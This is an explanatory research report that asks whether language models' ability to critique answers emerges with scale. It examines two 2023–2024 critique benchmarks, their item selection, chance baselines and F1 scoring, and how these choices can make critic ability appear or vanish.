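# Does the ability to critique emerge with scale in language models?

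## Critique, chance level and emergence: the terms of the question

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can both write answers and assess them. A critique is an assessment that points out flaws in an answer. Since 2023, several research groups have tested how well models produce critiques, and some report that small models do no better than guessing while large ones succeed.

In one example of critique, PaLM-2-L, the largest of the PaLM-2 models that Google released in 2023, evaluated its own answer to a word problem. A shop sells razors in packs of four at $4 a pack and offers two packs for the price of one. A buyer with a $2 coupon takes two packs, and the task is to find the cost of each razor. PaLM-2-L included the price of both packs, got $6 for eight razors and answered 75 cents. Researchers then gave the model the question and its answer and asked for an analysis.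 The analysis counted the second pack as free, calculated $2 for eight razors, or 25 cents each, and ended with the judgment "incorrect".

The example comes from *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which defines critique ability as the capacity to identify flaws in a model's responses. The model that looks for flaws is the critic, the answer it assesses is the judged response, and its final "correct" or "incorrect" is the verdict. Because PaLM-2-L was assessing its own answer, this was also a self-critique.

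The question matters because people may come to depend on critics for work they cannot easily check themselves. Developers train many models on human ratings of their output, but McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, expect that even experts will soon be unable to rate the output of more capable models reliably. Critics can help because confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), people shown model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Software developers now use model critics routinely. At OpenAI a model reviews every proposed code change, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025). In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders,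 paid for by a vendor of AI code review, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). If only large models can critique, cheaper ones cannot do this job, and developers cannot use tests on small models to predict when the ability will arrive.

A critic that can find flaws may still fail to help. McAleese and colleagues found that their critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simple schemes for helping people check a model they knew was usually right, and found no overall advantage. A critic at chance level could do harm in such a setting because its users might trust it anyway.

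### Scale, families and tuning

"Large" can refer to a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, or to the computation spent on training it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The two usually but not always rise together. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, point out that Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier model, but used about as much training computation. Saunders and colleagues had five models that were not directly comparable, so they ranked them by prediction error after fine-tuning instead of by either measure. Some developers don't publish a numerical size; Google gave PaLM-2's sizes only as labels such as S, M and L, and OpenAI disclosed no size for ChatGPT.

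Comparisons are cleanest within a model family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer built and trained in much the same way. Across families, training data, design and many other factors vary along with size.

The effects of tuning are also easy to mistake for the effects of size. A pretrained model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to carry out requests. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave models pairs of program functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. Their net score is the share of pairs a model judges correctly minus the share it gets backwards, so guessing scores zero. The pretrained version of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, scored −0.02 and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.12. In a chart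 comparing small pretrained models with large tuned ones, that gain would look like an effect of scale.

### What a score at chance level can hide

Chance level is the score that guessing would earn. The mathematics part of Luo and colleagues' benchmark holds 568 correct and 568 incorrect judged responses, so a critic that flips a coin gets 50% of its verdicts right. A critic that answers "incorrect" every time also gets 50%. To see why, let *a* be the share of incorrect responses that the critic calls incorrect, and *b* the share of correct responses that it calls incorrect. On a balanced set:

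accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*)

The flag rate, the share of all responses that the critic calls incorrect, is ½(*a* + *b*). When *a* and *b* are equal, accuracy is 50% at any flag rate.

So a critic that scores 50% may be weighing each answer but unable to tell good from bad, or it may heavily favour one verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models, and 37 had net scores statistically indistinguishable from zero. The flag rates of those 37 ranged from 3% to 100%. Of the 68 models, 64 gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than independent guessing would. The models were responding to the code, but mostly to the parts that the repair had not changed.

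A leaning toward one answer can also hide an ability that exists. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models that checked feedback on students' programs accepted more than 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. A critic with exactly those rates (*a* = 0.25, *b* = 0.04) would have an accuracy of only 60.5% on a balanced set. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates discrimination (how well an observer tells two things apart) from the observer's readiness to give one answer. By its simplest formula, a critic with the same discrimination and no leaning would score about 70%. That figure is rough because the formula assumes that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of item. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that it did not in the three models tested.

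Some critics give no readable verdict. Luo and colleagues searched each output for a fixed closing phrase and counted the verdict as "correct" if the phrase was missing. They describe such cases as rare, but a model that never produced the phrase would have scored exactly 50%. The problem is probably worst for small models. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that models with 32 billion parameters or fewer struggled to follow the required format as the tasks grew more complex.

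The limit on how much a model can write also affects its score, and not only by making some verdicts unreadable. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges that could see the reference answer. A Llama model with one billion parameters scored 43% with a limit of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and 66% with a limit of 8,192. Its unreadable verdicts fell only from 6% to just under 3%, so most of the gain came from better verdicts. Large models can also leave out the verdict when the limit is low. GPT-5.2 did so in 19% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's samples with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and in none with a limit of 32,768.

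Chance level also changes with the scoring rule. Many studies use an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two rates, which is low whenever either rate is low. They do not all use the same two rates. Cichoń and Dmitruk combine precision (the share of flagged items that really are flawed) with recall (the share of flawed items that get flagged). *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) combines accuracy on correct answers with accuracy on incorrect ones. On a balanced set, critics with no discrimination at all would be expected to score as follows:

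| Scoring rule | Coin flip | Always "incorrect" | Always "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 from precision and recall | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| F1 from the two accuracies | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Both members of a pair right | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Under the third rule, if a family's small models always give one verdict and its large models guess at random, scores would rise from 0 to 0.50. The curve would look like a new ability even though none of the models could critique.

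### What "emergent" claims

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. A standard example is three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion.

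The word can carry at least three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

One claim is that the rise is sharp. Whether it looks sharp depends on which models are plotted. The addition figures, for example, don't show whether accuracy jumped or climbed steadily between 13 and 175 billion parameters. It also depends on the metric, and some researchers hold that the metric creates the jump.

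Another is that small models' results don't show whether larger models will have an ability. Wei and colleagues' best example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed to beat chance on it even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later model of the same general design, beat chance at 540 billion parameters. Thresholds can also fall in later models. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters was near chance, a PaLM model with 62 billion did better than chance, possibly because of better training data. A claim that an ability "emerges at 100 billion parameters" therefore applies only to a particular set of models at a particular date.

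The most demanding claim of emergence is that something inside the model has reorganised. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would reserve the word "emergence" for this case. They require both successful performance and new, simpler internal representations that account for it, but the change need not be abrupt. On their view, no accuracy curve, whatever its shape, could settle whether an ability has emerged.

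Some evidence of the right type exists for critique. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of four models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and intervenes on it to test its role in detecting errors. To show emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, one would also want smaller models in which no such direction can be found. Even then, a larger model that scores better may only be using information that a smaller one already contains. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and it ranked the flawed function above its repaired version in 78% of pairs matched for length, against 64% for a classifier given only the code's vocabulary. Yet the written verdicts of three of those models were near chance, so information about the flaw was present in the network but did not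 reach the verdict.

### How the hypothesis arose for critique

Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities included one related to self-critique. Researchers had asked models to propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. This worked better than the standard way of measuring a model's confidence only in the largest model they tested, which had 52 billion parameters. Because the result compares two measures of confidence, it does not show whether the smaller models could recognise their errors.

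In March 2023 Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, directly conjectured that the ability to critique emerges with scale, after asking chatbots to check their own work. Jang had asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's chatbot Claude for a poem that does not rhyme. All three poems rhymed, and Jang asked each chatbot whether its poem met the assignment. GPT-4 apologised and wrote a better one, though parts of it still rhymed. GPT-3.5 replied that its poem contained no rhymes, and Claude also defended its poem.

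Jang next tried a river-crossing puzzle with the usual rules changed so that the lion could not be left with either the goat or the cabbage. GPT-4 took the goat across first, which left the lion with the cabbage. When asked, it recognised that it had answered the familiar version of the puzzle, but its new plan also began with the goat. The other chatbots insisted that their solutions were right. GPT-4 also failed to correct its product of two five-digit numbers. It acknowledged that its answer was wrong and replaced it with another wrong one.

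Jang took this to suggest an ability that emerges at some scale of model size and data quality, but called the examples anecdotal and acknowledged that OpenAI might have an undisclosed trick in training or running the model. This caution was warranted because the sizes of these chatbots were not public, they came from two developers, and each judged a different poem. Nearly all the judged responses were also wrong, so a model that habitually apologised would have looked like a good critic. Jang considered this and confirmed that GPT-4 stood by its answers when the numbers to be multiplied were below 20. But those problems are easy, so the check is only weak evidence of whether GPT-4 would defend a correct answer to a hard question.

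Luo and colleagues examined the conjecture later that year with a benchmark of about 3,200 judged responses. Only the largest pretrained model clearly beat chance. They scored only the critic's verdict, on the grounds that sound analysis and correct conclusions tend to go together. Under that rule, a critic that rejected the 75-cent answer to the razor problem because it had misread the coupon would receive full credit.

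Later studies score verdicts by F1, or have people or a strong model grade the text of the critique. The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. In *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark that includes images, o4-mini gave the most accurate verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the highest-rated critiques. Other tests require the critic to locate the error, as McAleese and colleagues did when they checked whether a critique named a bug that someone had planted in the code. The remaining approach is to give the critique to a model and see whether the answer improves. Saunders and colleagues did this with summaries, using revisions written without a critique as the baseline.

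## The 2023 benchmark on which only the largest model beat chance

Luo and colleagues named their benchmark CriticBench. Lin and colleagues, who objected that earlier research had covered too few models and datasets, used the same name for their own benchmark in *CriticBench* (2024), so this report calls the 2023 benchmark CriticBench (Luo). The items in CriticBench (Luo) went through several rounds of selection, which may partly explain why most critics scored near 50%.

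### Selecting the items

The questions came from three existing tests. GSM8K contains word problems in school mathematics, including the one about razors. HumanEval contains 164 short Python programming tasks, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Luo and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA so that a program could mark the answers.

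Five sizes of PaLM-2 (XXS, XS, S, M and L) then answered the questions, along with a version of PaLM-2-S trained further on code, which attempted only the programming tasks. Each model made 64 attempts at every mathematics problem or factual question it was given and 100 at every programming task, for a total of about 780,000 responses. A program labelled the responses by comparing final answers with the known ones or, for code, by running unit tests, which check whether a function returns the expected output. Because the label depends only on the result, a response that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning counts as correct, and a critic that rejects it for that reasoning is marked wrong.

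Luo and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect response from each model's attempts at a question, which cut the pool to about 15,000. They chose the incorrect response from those that gave the model's most common wrong answer, because picking at random would have brought in many obvious errors. For example, if 50 of a model's 100 attempts give the right answer x, 40 give y and 10 give z, the incorrect response comes from the 40 that give y. Programs have no final answer to count, so for code the researchers chose among the failing programs that passed the most unit tests. Such a program usually works but mishandles some special case.

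In mathematics and question answering, longer responses were also more likely to be selected. Two extra sentences made a mathematics response about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Earlier research had linked longer reasoning to higher accuracy, so Luo and colleagues expected long correct responses to include fewer lucky guesses and long incorrect ones to be more persuasive. They left all responses from the XXS and XS models out of the final benchmark because their quality was very low.

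The last filter removed questions that were too easy or too hard. It used a measure called the correctness rate:

correctness rate = attempts giving the right answer ÷ attempts giving the commonest wrong answer

For the example with 100 attempts, the rate is 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25. For the razor problem it was 0.93, so PaLM-2-L answered 25 cents slightly less often than it gave its most common wrong answer. A very high rate means the model nearly always answers correctly. A rate near zero means the question is too hard for it or the official answer is wrong. Luo and colleagues kept questions with rates near 1, which the model answers correctly about as often as it gives its most common wrong answer.

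For code, they used a looser rule and removed only the tasks for which correct programs outnumbered incorrect ones. They kept the hardest tasks because they had only 164 to start with, and they warned that this might make the code part harder than the other two.

| Part | Rates kept | Judged responses | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.35 to 1.41 | 1,136 | 568 | 568 |
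| Code (HumanEval) | 1 or less | 1,082 | 541 | 541 |
| Question answering (TruthfulQA) | 0.35 to 2.83 | 1,016 | 508 | 508 |

The filter may not have been applied strictly. Luo and colleagues print one sample entry for each part, and all three exceed the stated limits, with rates of 2.97 for mathematics, 1.08 for code and 16 for question answering. The samples may date from an earlier stage of the work. Outsiders could not check, because the dataset was still unreleased when *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with other benchmarks. *CriticEval* also listed it as having no human annotation.

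### The test and its results

Each critic's prompt began with general guidelines and a few worked examples of critiques (five for mathematics, five for question answering and three for code). It put the critic in the position of a teacher marking a student's work without an answer key. The critic then wrote an analysis of the response and ended with a verdict. Luo and colleagues included worked examples because instructions alone can make a pretrained model look less capable than it is. They ran every critic eight times at a temperature of 0.6, at which the output varies from run to run, and averaged the accuracy of the verdicts.

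The critics were the five sizes of PaLM-2 and models from Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2 families. Luo and colleagues also ran ChatGPT, but only for reference, because its size was undisclosed and it had been instruction-tuned.

In mathematics and question answering, all the models of medium size or smaller did about as well as guessing, and only PaLM-2-L did clearly better. On code, even PaLM-2-L, the strongest pretrained model, reached only 54.14%.

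Luo and colleagues concluded that the results support Jang's conjecture and that the ability to critique is a sign of a strong model. They argued that scores on code were low because judging a program without running it is hard even for expert software engineers, and they expected a critic with access to a code interpreter to do much better. This is plausible, but the code part was also difficult because it kept the hardest questions and used the incorrect programs that came closest to passing.

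The prompt for code also conflicts with the labels. Under its guidelines, the critic should reject programs that take prohibitively long to run. One of the three worked examples gives the verdict "incorrect" to a function that correctly counts the paths across a grid, because its running time grows exponentially. The benchmark's labels came from unit tests, which a slow program can pass, so a critic that followed the guidelines would lose points on any slow program that passed. How much this matters depends on how many such programs the benchmark contains.

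### Missing verdicts

The rule of counting a missing verdict as "correct" pulls scores towards 50%. Whether it could have produced the flat scores of the smaller models depends on how many verdicts were missing. Let *m* be the share of outputs without a verdict, and suppose that it is the same for correct and incorrect responses. If the critic's accuracy on the remaining outputs is *A*, then:

measured accuracy = ½*m* + (1 − *m*)*A* = ½ + (1 − *m*)(*A* − ½)

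A critic with a true accuracy of 65% that omits 5% of its verdicts would score about 64%. It would have to omit 87% of them to score 52%. Luo and colleagues call such omissions rare, so the rule for omitted verdicts had little effect unless the small models omitted far more than that description suggests.

Other evidence on PaLM-2 is consistent with them. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) tested three sizes of PaLM-2 on judging whether factual claims were true. The researchers could not extract an answer from 2% of the XXS model's outputs and 0.03% of the L model's. The prompt was different, so the rates may not be exactly the same here, but they would have to be many times higher to matter. They are also not evidence about the LLaMA models.

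Later studies handle missing verdicts differently. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores a missing verdict as half right. On a balanced set, this gives the same average as the 2023 rule without making the critic look lenient. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) discards outputs without a verdict. This avoids pulling scores towards 50%, but it can overstate the accuracy of a critic that tends to run out of space on the hardest items.

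### A critic that only re-solves the problem

The way Luo and colleagues selected the items is a more serious difficulty. A critic can judge a response without examining its reasoning, by solving the problem itself and rejecting the response if the final answers differ. The calculation below is not in their paper, but it follows from their description of how they built the benchmark.

Let *p* be the probability that the critic reaches the right answer when it solves the problem, and *q* the probability that it reaches the popular wrong answer. Faced with a correct response, it gives the right verdict with probability *p*. An incorrect response contains the popular wrong answer, so the critic rejects it unless it makes the same mistake, which gives a probability of 1 − *q*. On a balanced set:

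accuracy = ½*p* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½ + ½(*p* − *q*)

The critic is at chance when *p* equals *q*, no matter how often it solves the problem. If it tends to give the same answers as the model that wrote the response, then *p* ÷ *q* is the correctness rate. A filter that keeps questions with a correctness rate near 1 therefore keeps those on which this critic scores about 50%.

In the example with 50 right answers, 40 of y and 10 of z, the critic's accuracy would be 55%. If the incorrect response had been a random one instead of a popular one, the accuracy would have been 58%. Across the range of rates allowed in mathematics, a re-solving critic's accuracy on any question would be between 26% and 59%. Both limits apply when the model never gives a third answer. The range of rates also extends further below 1 than above it, so the average accuracy would be under 50% unless the questions cluster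 near the top. The ceiling for question answering is higher, at 74%.

These limits apply to a critic that is as good at the problems as the model that wrote the responses. A stronger critic will solve many of the problems on which a weaker model wavered. In the final benchmark, the responses in mathematics and question answering came from the S, M and L models. The sample entries list a generating model beside each rate, which suggests that Luo and colleagues used each model's own rate to filter its own questions. If so, PaLM-2-M would gain on questions that had troubled the S model, break even on its own, and lose on questions hard enough to trouble the L model. PaLM-2-L would gain on the first two groups and break even on the last. With invented but reasonable numbers, and equal shares of responses from each model, the result might look like this:

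| Re-solving critic | Responses by S | Responses by M | Responses by L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-M | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| PaLM-2-L | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

Here the medium model scores at chance and the largest model clearly beats chance, though neither has examined any of the reasoning. The largest model does better only because it solves more problems. The smallest models would also score near 50%, or slightly below, because they would seldom reach either the right answer or the popular wrong one.

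Real critics work like this to some extent. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as critics and found that the models tended to write their own solution and compare the response with it. On hard problems, when a critic rejected a correct response, its own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. Critics also scored below chance on hard questions in natural-language reasoning, which the formula allows when the popular wrong answer is more tempting than the right one. Lu and colleagues found that the more a critic's own solutions resembled those of the model it was judging, the more often it accepted wrong answers. Re-solving might explain this too, since similarity raises *q* in the formula. Because PaLM-2 wrote every response in CriticBench (Luo), this effect would put PaLM-2 critics at a disadvantage against equally skilled critics from another family.

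Luo and colleagues report one result that also fits the formula. Without the filter, the critics were more accurate on questions that the model answered with more certainty. They took this as support for the filter, since it showed that questions that are hard to answer are also hard to critique. A critic that re-solves the question would produce the same pattern, but so would one that checks every step and finds hard problems harder to check, so the correlation doesn't show which kind of critic these were.

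The calculation does not apply to code, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. It also assumes that the critic's own solution is independent of the response, although a critic that has just read a persuasive wrong answer may be drawn towards it. Not all the worked examples in the prompt encourage re-solving the problem. In one, a student divides the cost of a circus trip equally among six children and two adults, although children's tickets are half price. The critique in the example rejects the answer because it assumes equal ticket prices, but never works out the true price.

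Some evidence also suggests that a model can judge answers much better than its own success rate on the questions would allow. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, yet GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts on answers. By the formula, a critic with that success rate that judged answers by re-solving the questions could reach at most 58% on a balanced set. This comparison is fair only if the answers were balanced. If most of them were wrong, a poor solver would get most verdicts right by failing to arrive at the same answer.

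A better test comes from a method that Luo and colleagues propose for improving a model's answers. The model answers a question 64 times and judges each answer, and the most common answer among those it accepts becomes the final one. With PaLM-2-L, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 91.3% for an ordinary majority vote to 92.7%. If the model judged answers only by re-solving the problem, it would accept each answer about as often as it produced it, and the most common answer would nearly always stay the same. The gain is about 18 problems on the full test set of 1,319, so the verdicts probably contained some information that the answers did not. The evidence is thin, however, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 gained only 0.5 and 0.4 points, and the rule for choosing which questions to check was different for GPT-4.

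Larger PaLM-2 models were also better than smaller ones at judging their own mathematics answers. If those items had passed through the same filter, we would not expect this pattern from models that only solved the problems again. So PaLM-2-L may well have had some real skill at checking, but we can't tell from its benchmark score how much of its lead came from that skill and how much from being better at mathematics.

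### One model above the floor

The evidence for a jump comes from a single model, PaLM-2-L. Without parameter counts for PaLM-2, we can't tell how much larger L is than M. The ability may appear suddenly between those sizes, or it may grow steadily. If a model's lead over chance grew fivefold with each step in size, from 0.6 points for S to 3 for M and 15 for L, a chart would still show a flat line followed by a jump. Telling these cases apart would require several models of known size that score above chance. No LLaMA or LLaMA-2 model clearly beat chance, so neither family repeated the pattern.

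The flat part of the line is less informative than it looks. With 1,136 judged responses, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.5 percentage points:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,136) ≈ 0.015

Averaging eight runs reduces the randomness in the critic's output, but not the error from which questions happened to be in the benchmark. With this much error, a critic needs a true accuracy of about 54% to have an 80% chance of scoring detectably above chance. Such a critic flags incorrect responses 8 percentage points more often than correct ones. A small model with half that advantage has some ability to critique, but this benchmark usually couldn't distinguish it from guessing.

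The uncertainty may be larger for code, because the 1,082 judged responses cover at most 164 tasks. If the responses were all independent, PaLM-2-L's 54.14% would be 2.7 standard errors above chance. If instead a critic that succeeded with one model's pair of programs for a task always succeeded with every other model's pair for that task, the standard error would be nearly 3 points, and the lead over chance would be only 1.5 standard errors. The true lead is probably between 1.5 and 2.7 standard errors, so the code result is weak evidence that even the largest model could judge programs.

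Question difficulty can also change the shape of the curve. Zhou and colleagues sorted problems by how often a range of models solved them, and compared each critic's accuracy with its own ability to solve problems. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose almost linearly. On easy problems it rose sharply once critics could solve about 90% of them, while on hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 65%. The same critics could appear to improve steadily, suddenly or hardly at all, depending on which problems a researcher kept.

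How well a model critiques also depends on which model made the errors. In the same study, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. For their benchmark, Luo and colleagues removed the responses of their two weakest models and picked the most convincing errors from the rest. This makes sense for separating the best critics from the others, but it removes the obvious mistakes that a small critic would have had the best chance of catching. That makes it harder to tell a weak critic from a useless one.

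A smaller PaLM-2 model did beat chance on a different task. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* tested how well the models judged factual claims. The XXS model was close to guessing because it called 95% of the true claims false. The S model recognised 67% of the true claims and the L model 83%, and both were still about as good at spotting false ones. Recognising a false claim depends more on knowledge than on checking an argument, so this does not contradict the 2023 results. However, it does limit the finding that only the largest model beat chance to the items in CriticBench (Luo), rather than PaLM-2 in general.

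The effect of size is easier to study in newer models because many developers now publish parameter counts. Lu and colleagues tested 21 tuned models from four families on nine datasets, including GSM8K, without selecting questions on which the models wavered. Verdict accuracy consistently improved with size within the families. This supports the broad claim that larger models are better critics, without relying on a single largest model.

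Two findings from 2023 hold up. PaLM-2-L could tell correct from incorrect responses in mathematics and question answering. It scored above 50% on a balanced set, which a model cannot do just by favoring one verdict or leaving verdicts out. The smaller pretrained models could not reliably catch persuasive errors. If they could have done so by any method, including solving the problems again, they would have scored well above chance. A developer in 2023 therefore had good reason not to use one of these smaller models, without further training, to check a stronger model's work. It remains open whether they had no ability to critique or too little for this benchmark to detect.

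## Seventeen models judged by F1 score: a threshold near 13 billion parameters

CriticBench (Lin, 2024) tested more critics on a wider range of tasks. It reports that models with more than 13 billion parameters have some ability to critique, meaning that they score better than random guessing. This threshold depends heavily on the use of F1 as the scoring rule, because a critic can tell right answers from wrong ones and still have an F1 score below the guessing baseline.

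### Judged responses, labels and prompts

The benchmark holds 3,825 judged responses to questions from 15 existing datasets in five domains: mathematics, commonsense, symbolic reasoning, code and algorithmic tasks. The datasets include GSM8K and HumanEval, which Luo and colleagues also used. The symbolic questions involve dates, small tables and the positions of coloured objects. The algorithmic tasks are simple but fiddly, such as repeating "all cars eat gas" four times and, on odd turns, leaving out the words that start with a vowel.

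Eight models wrote the responses: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of LLaMA-2 and three sizes of Vicuna, a family of open chatbots. Lin and colleagues discarded responses that contained no valid reasoning and sampled at random from the rest. They did not select questions on which a model's answers were inconsistent, or look for persuasive errors. So, unlike CriticBench (Luo), this benchmark does not push a critic's score towards chance if the critic merely re-solves each problem.

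The labels are stricter too. A program compared each response with the official answer, GPT-4 assessed it as well, and people settled the disagreements. This caught some right answers with bad reasoning behind them. In one response, the reasoning concludes that two machines need 120 minutes to make ten yo-yos, but the chosen answer is option C, 36 minutes, which happens to be correct. The program accepted this response, but the final label is "wrong". Another response, also labelled "wrong", passes its unit tests but recognises only 2, 3, 5 and 7 as prime numbers. GPT-4 helped to label the responses and was also one of the critics tested. This may have raised its score slightly, though hardly enough to explain its 22-point lead over the next critic.

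The 17 critics were 15 general-purpose models and two that other researchers had trained to critique. Lin and colleagues used three prompts. One asked only for a verdict, and another asked for an analysis followed by a verdict. The third, called few-shot, added worked examples of critiques. Pretrained models received only the few-shot prompt because they follow instructions poorly. Most of the comparisons between models use that prompt.

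The F1 score here is the version built from precision and recall. Let *w* be the share of responses that are wrong, *f* the critic's flag rate, and *t* the share of responses that are wrong and that the critic also flags. Precision is then *t* ÷ *f* and recall is *t* ÷ *w*, which gives:

F1 = 2*t* ÷ (*w* + *f*)

Lin and colleagues chose F1 because they expected it to work better with unequal numbers of right and wrong responses and with biased or unreliable critics. They scored the verdict and ignored the text of the critique because human graders are expensive, and GPT-4 makes mistakes and could not fairly grade its own critiques.

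### The scores behind the 13-billion claim

The stated baseline for random guessing is 50.80. With the few-shot prompt, the families that came in several sizes scored as follows:

| Family | 7B | 13B | 33B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, pretrained | 41.33 | 32.47 | – | 52.48 |
| LLaMA-2, chat | 42.31 | 47.79 | – | 59.92 |
| Vicuna | 40.56 | 46.05 | 51.83 | – |

Every model in the table with 13 billion parameters or fewer scored below the baseline and every larger one scored above it, which explains the claim. Outside these families, the pretrained Mixtral-8×7B scored 63.98, GPT-3.5 59.88 and GPT-4 86.04. All these models predate 2025, and newer small models may do much better.

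Two results weaken the evidence for a threshold near 13 billion parameters. Mistral-7B scored 55.70, higher than Vicuna-33B and the pretrained LLaMA-2-70B. The pretrained LLaMA-2 models' scores also fell by almost nine points between 7 and 13 billion parameters before rising. Neither a gradual gain from scale nor an ability that appears suddenly at a certain size would produce that drop.

The margins that define the threshold are also small. Vicuna-33B cleared the baseline by 1.03 points and LLaMA-2-70B by 1.68. For a critic that flips a coin on 3,825 responses, the standard error of the F1 score is about 0.9 points. Vicuna-33B's lead could easily be chance, and LLaMA-2-70B's is borderline. Mistral-7B's lead of 4.9 points is too large to attribute to chance.

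Tuning mattered about as much as size. At 13 billion parameters, the chat version of LLaMA-2 scored 15 points higher than the pretrained version. The two models trained to critique, Auto-J and UltraCM, also have 13 billion parameters, and both scored above 60 when asked for an analysis and a verdict.

### How a critic can score below random and still discriminate

The baseline F1 score of 50.80 is for a guesser that flags a random half of all responses. In CriticBench (Lin), 51.63% of the responses are wrong. The guesser would flag half of those, so *t* is half of 0.5163.

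Other guessers get other scores. If a critic flags responses at random at a rate *f*, then *t* equals *w* × *f*, and its expected score is:

F1 = 2*wf* ÷ (*w* + *f*)

This rises with *f*. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything, however rare the thing it is looking for. Here that strategy would earn:

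2 × 0.5163 ÷ (1 + 0.5163) ≈ 0.681

So a critic that rejects every response without reading it would score 68.1, higher than every few-shot score except GPT-4's.

The rest of the few-shot scores could all come from guessers with different flag rates. A guesser that flagged 34% of responses would match the pretrained LLaMA-2-7B, one that flagged 24% would match the 13B version, and one that flagged 53% would match the 70B version. Matching Mixtral's 63.98 would take a flag rate of 84%. The models weren't necessarily guessing, but the dip at 13 billion parameters could be a change in how readily the models flag responses, with no change in what they can detect. Checking this requires the flag rate for each few-shot run, and Lin and colleagues report flag rates only for two runs of Vicuna-13B with the other prompts.

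Those two runs are revealing. When the prompt asked only for a verdict, Vicuna-13B flagged 22.04% of responses and scored 40.99, almost ten points below the baseline. But a guesser with the same flag rate would be expected to score only 30.9. Turning the F1 formula around gives the share of responses that were both wrong and flagged:

*t* = ½ × 0.4099 × (0.5163 + 0.2204) ≈ 0.151

Dividing the share of responses that Vicuna-13B correctly flagged as wrong by the share it flagged overall gives a precision of 68.5%, compared with 51.6% for random guessing. The model flagged about 29% of the wrong responses and 14% of the right ones, a gap too wide to be plausibly due to chance with so many responses. It could distinguish wrong responses from right ones to some extent, but it strongly tended to accept both. By the simple formula from signal detection theory, a critic with the same ability to discriminate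 but no bias toward accepting or rejecting would have an accuracy of about 60% and an F1 score of about 61, ten points above the baseline.

When prompted to write an analysis first, Vicuna-13B flagged only 4.8% of responses, and its F1 score fell to 11.84. Its precision hardly changed, with about 70% of its flags correct. Nearly all of the drop came from the lower flag rate. Even if every flag had been correct, the score at that rate would have been only 17.

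The result also depends on which verdict the researchers treat as the positive class. F1 is asymmetric, as Lipton and colleagues point out, so swapping the two classes can change the score greatly. If Lin and colleagues had measured how well critics identify correct responses, Vicuna-13B would have scored about 66 on its first run and 65 on its second, compared with 49 for a coin flip. The same verdicts would then have been evidence that a 13-billion-parameter model can critique.

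These calculations assume that each published score was computed from all the responses pooled together. The caption to the results lists the scores as averages, and if each were a mean of separate F1 scores for the 15 datasets, the calculations would be only approximate. Pooling looks more likely because the baseline exactly matches the score for coin flipping on the pooled responses, and GPT-4's overall score is higher than 81.9, the mean of its scores in the five domains.

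F1 and accuracy can also rank critics differently in practice. In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained several versions of Llama-3-70B to check their own answers to competition mathematics. One version had an F1 score of 76.5 and an accuracy of 69.0%, while another had a lower F1 score (58.2) but a higher accuracy (71.8%). The first caught 94% of wrong answers, compared with 46% for the second. The comparison is not exact because each version judged its own answers, so the share of wrong answers differed between them.

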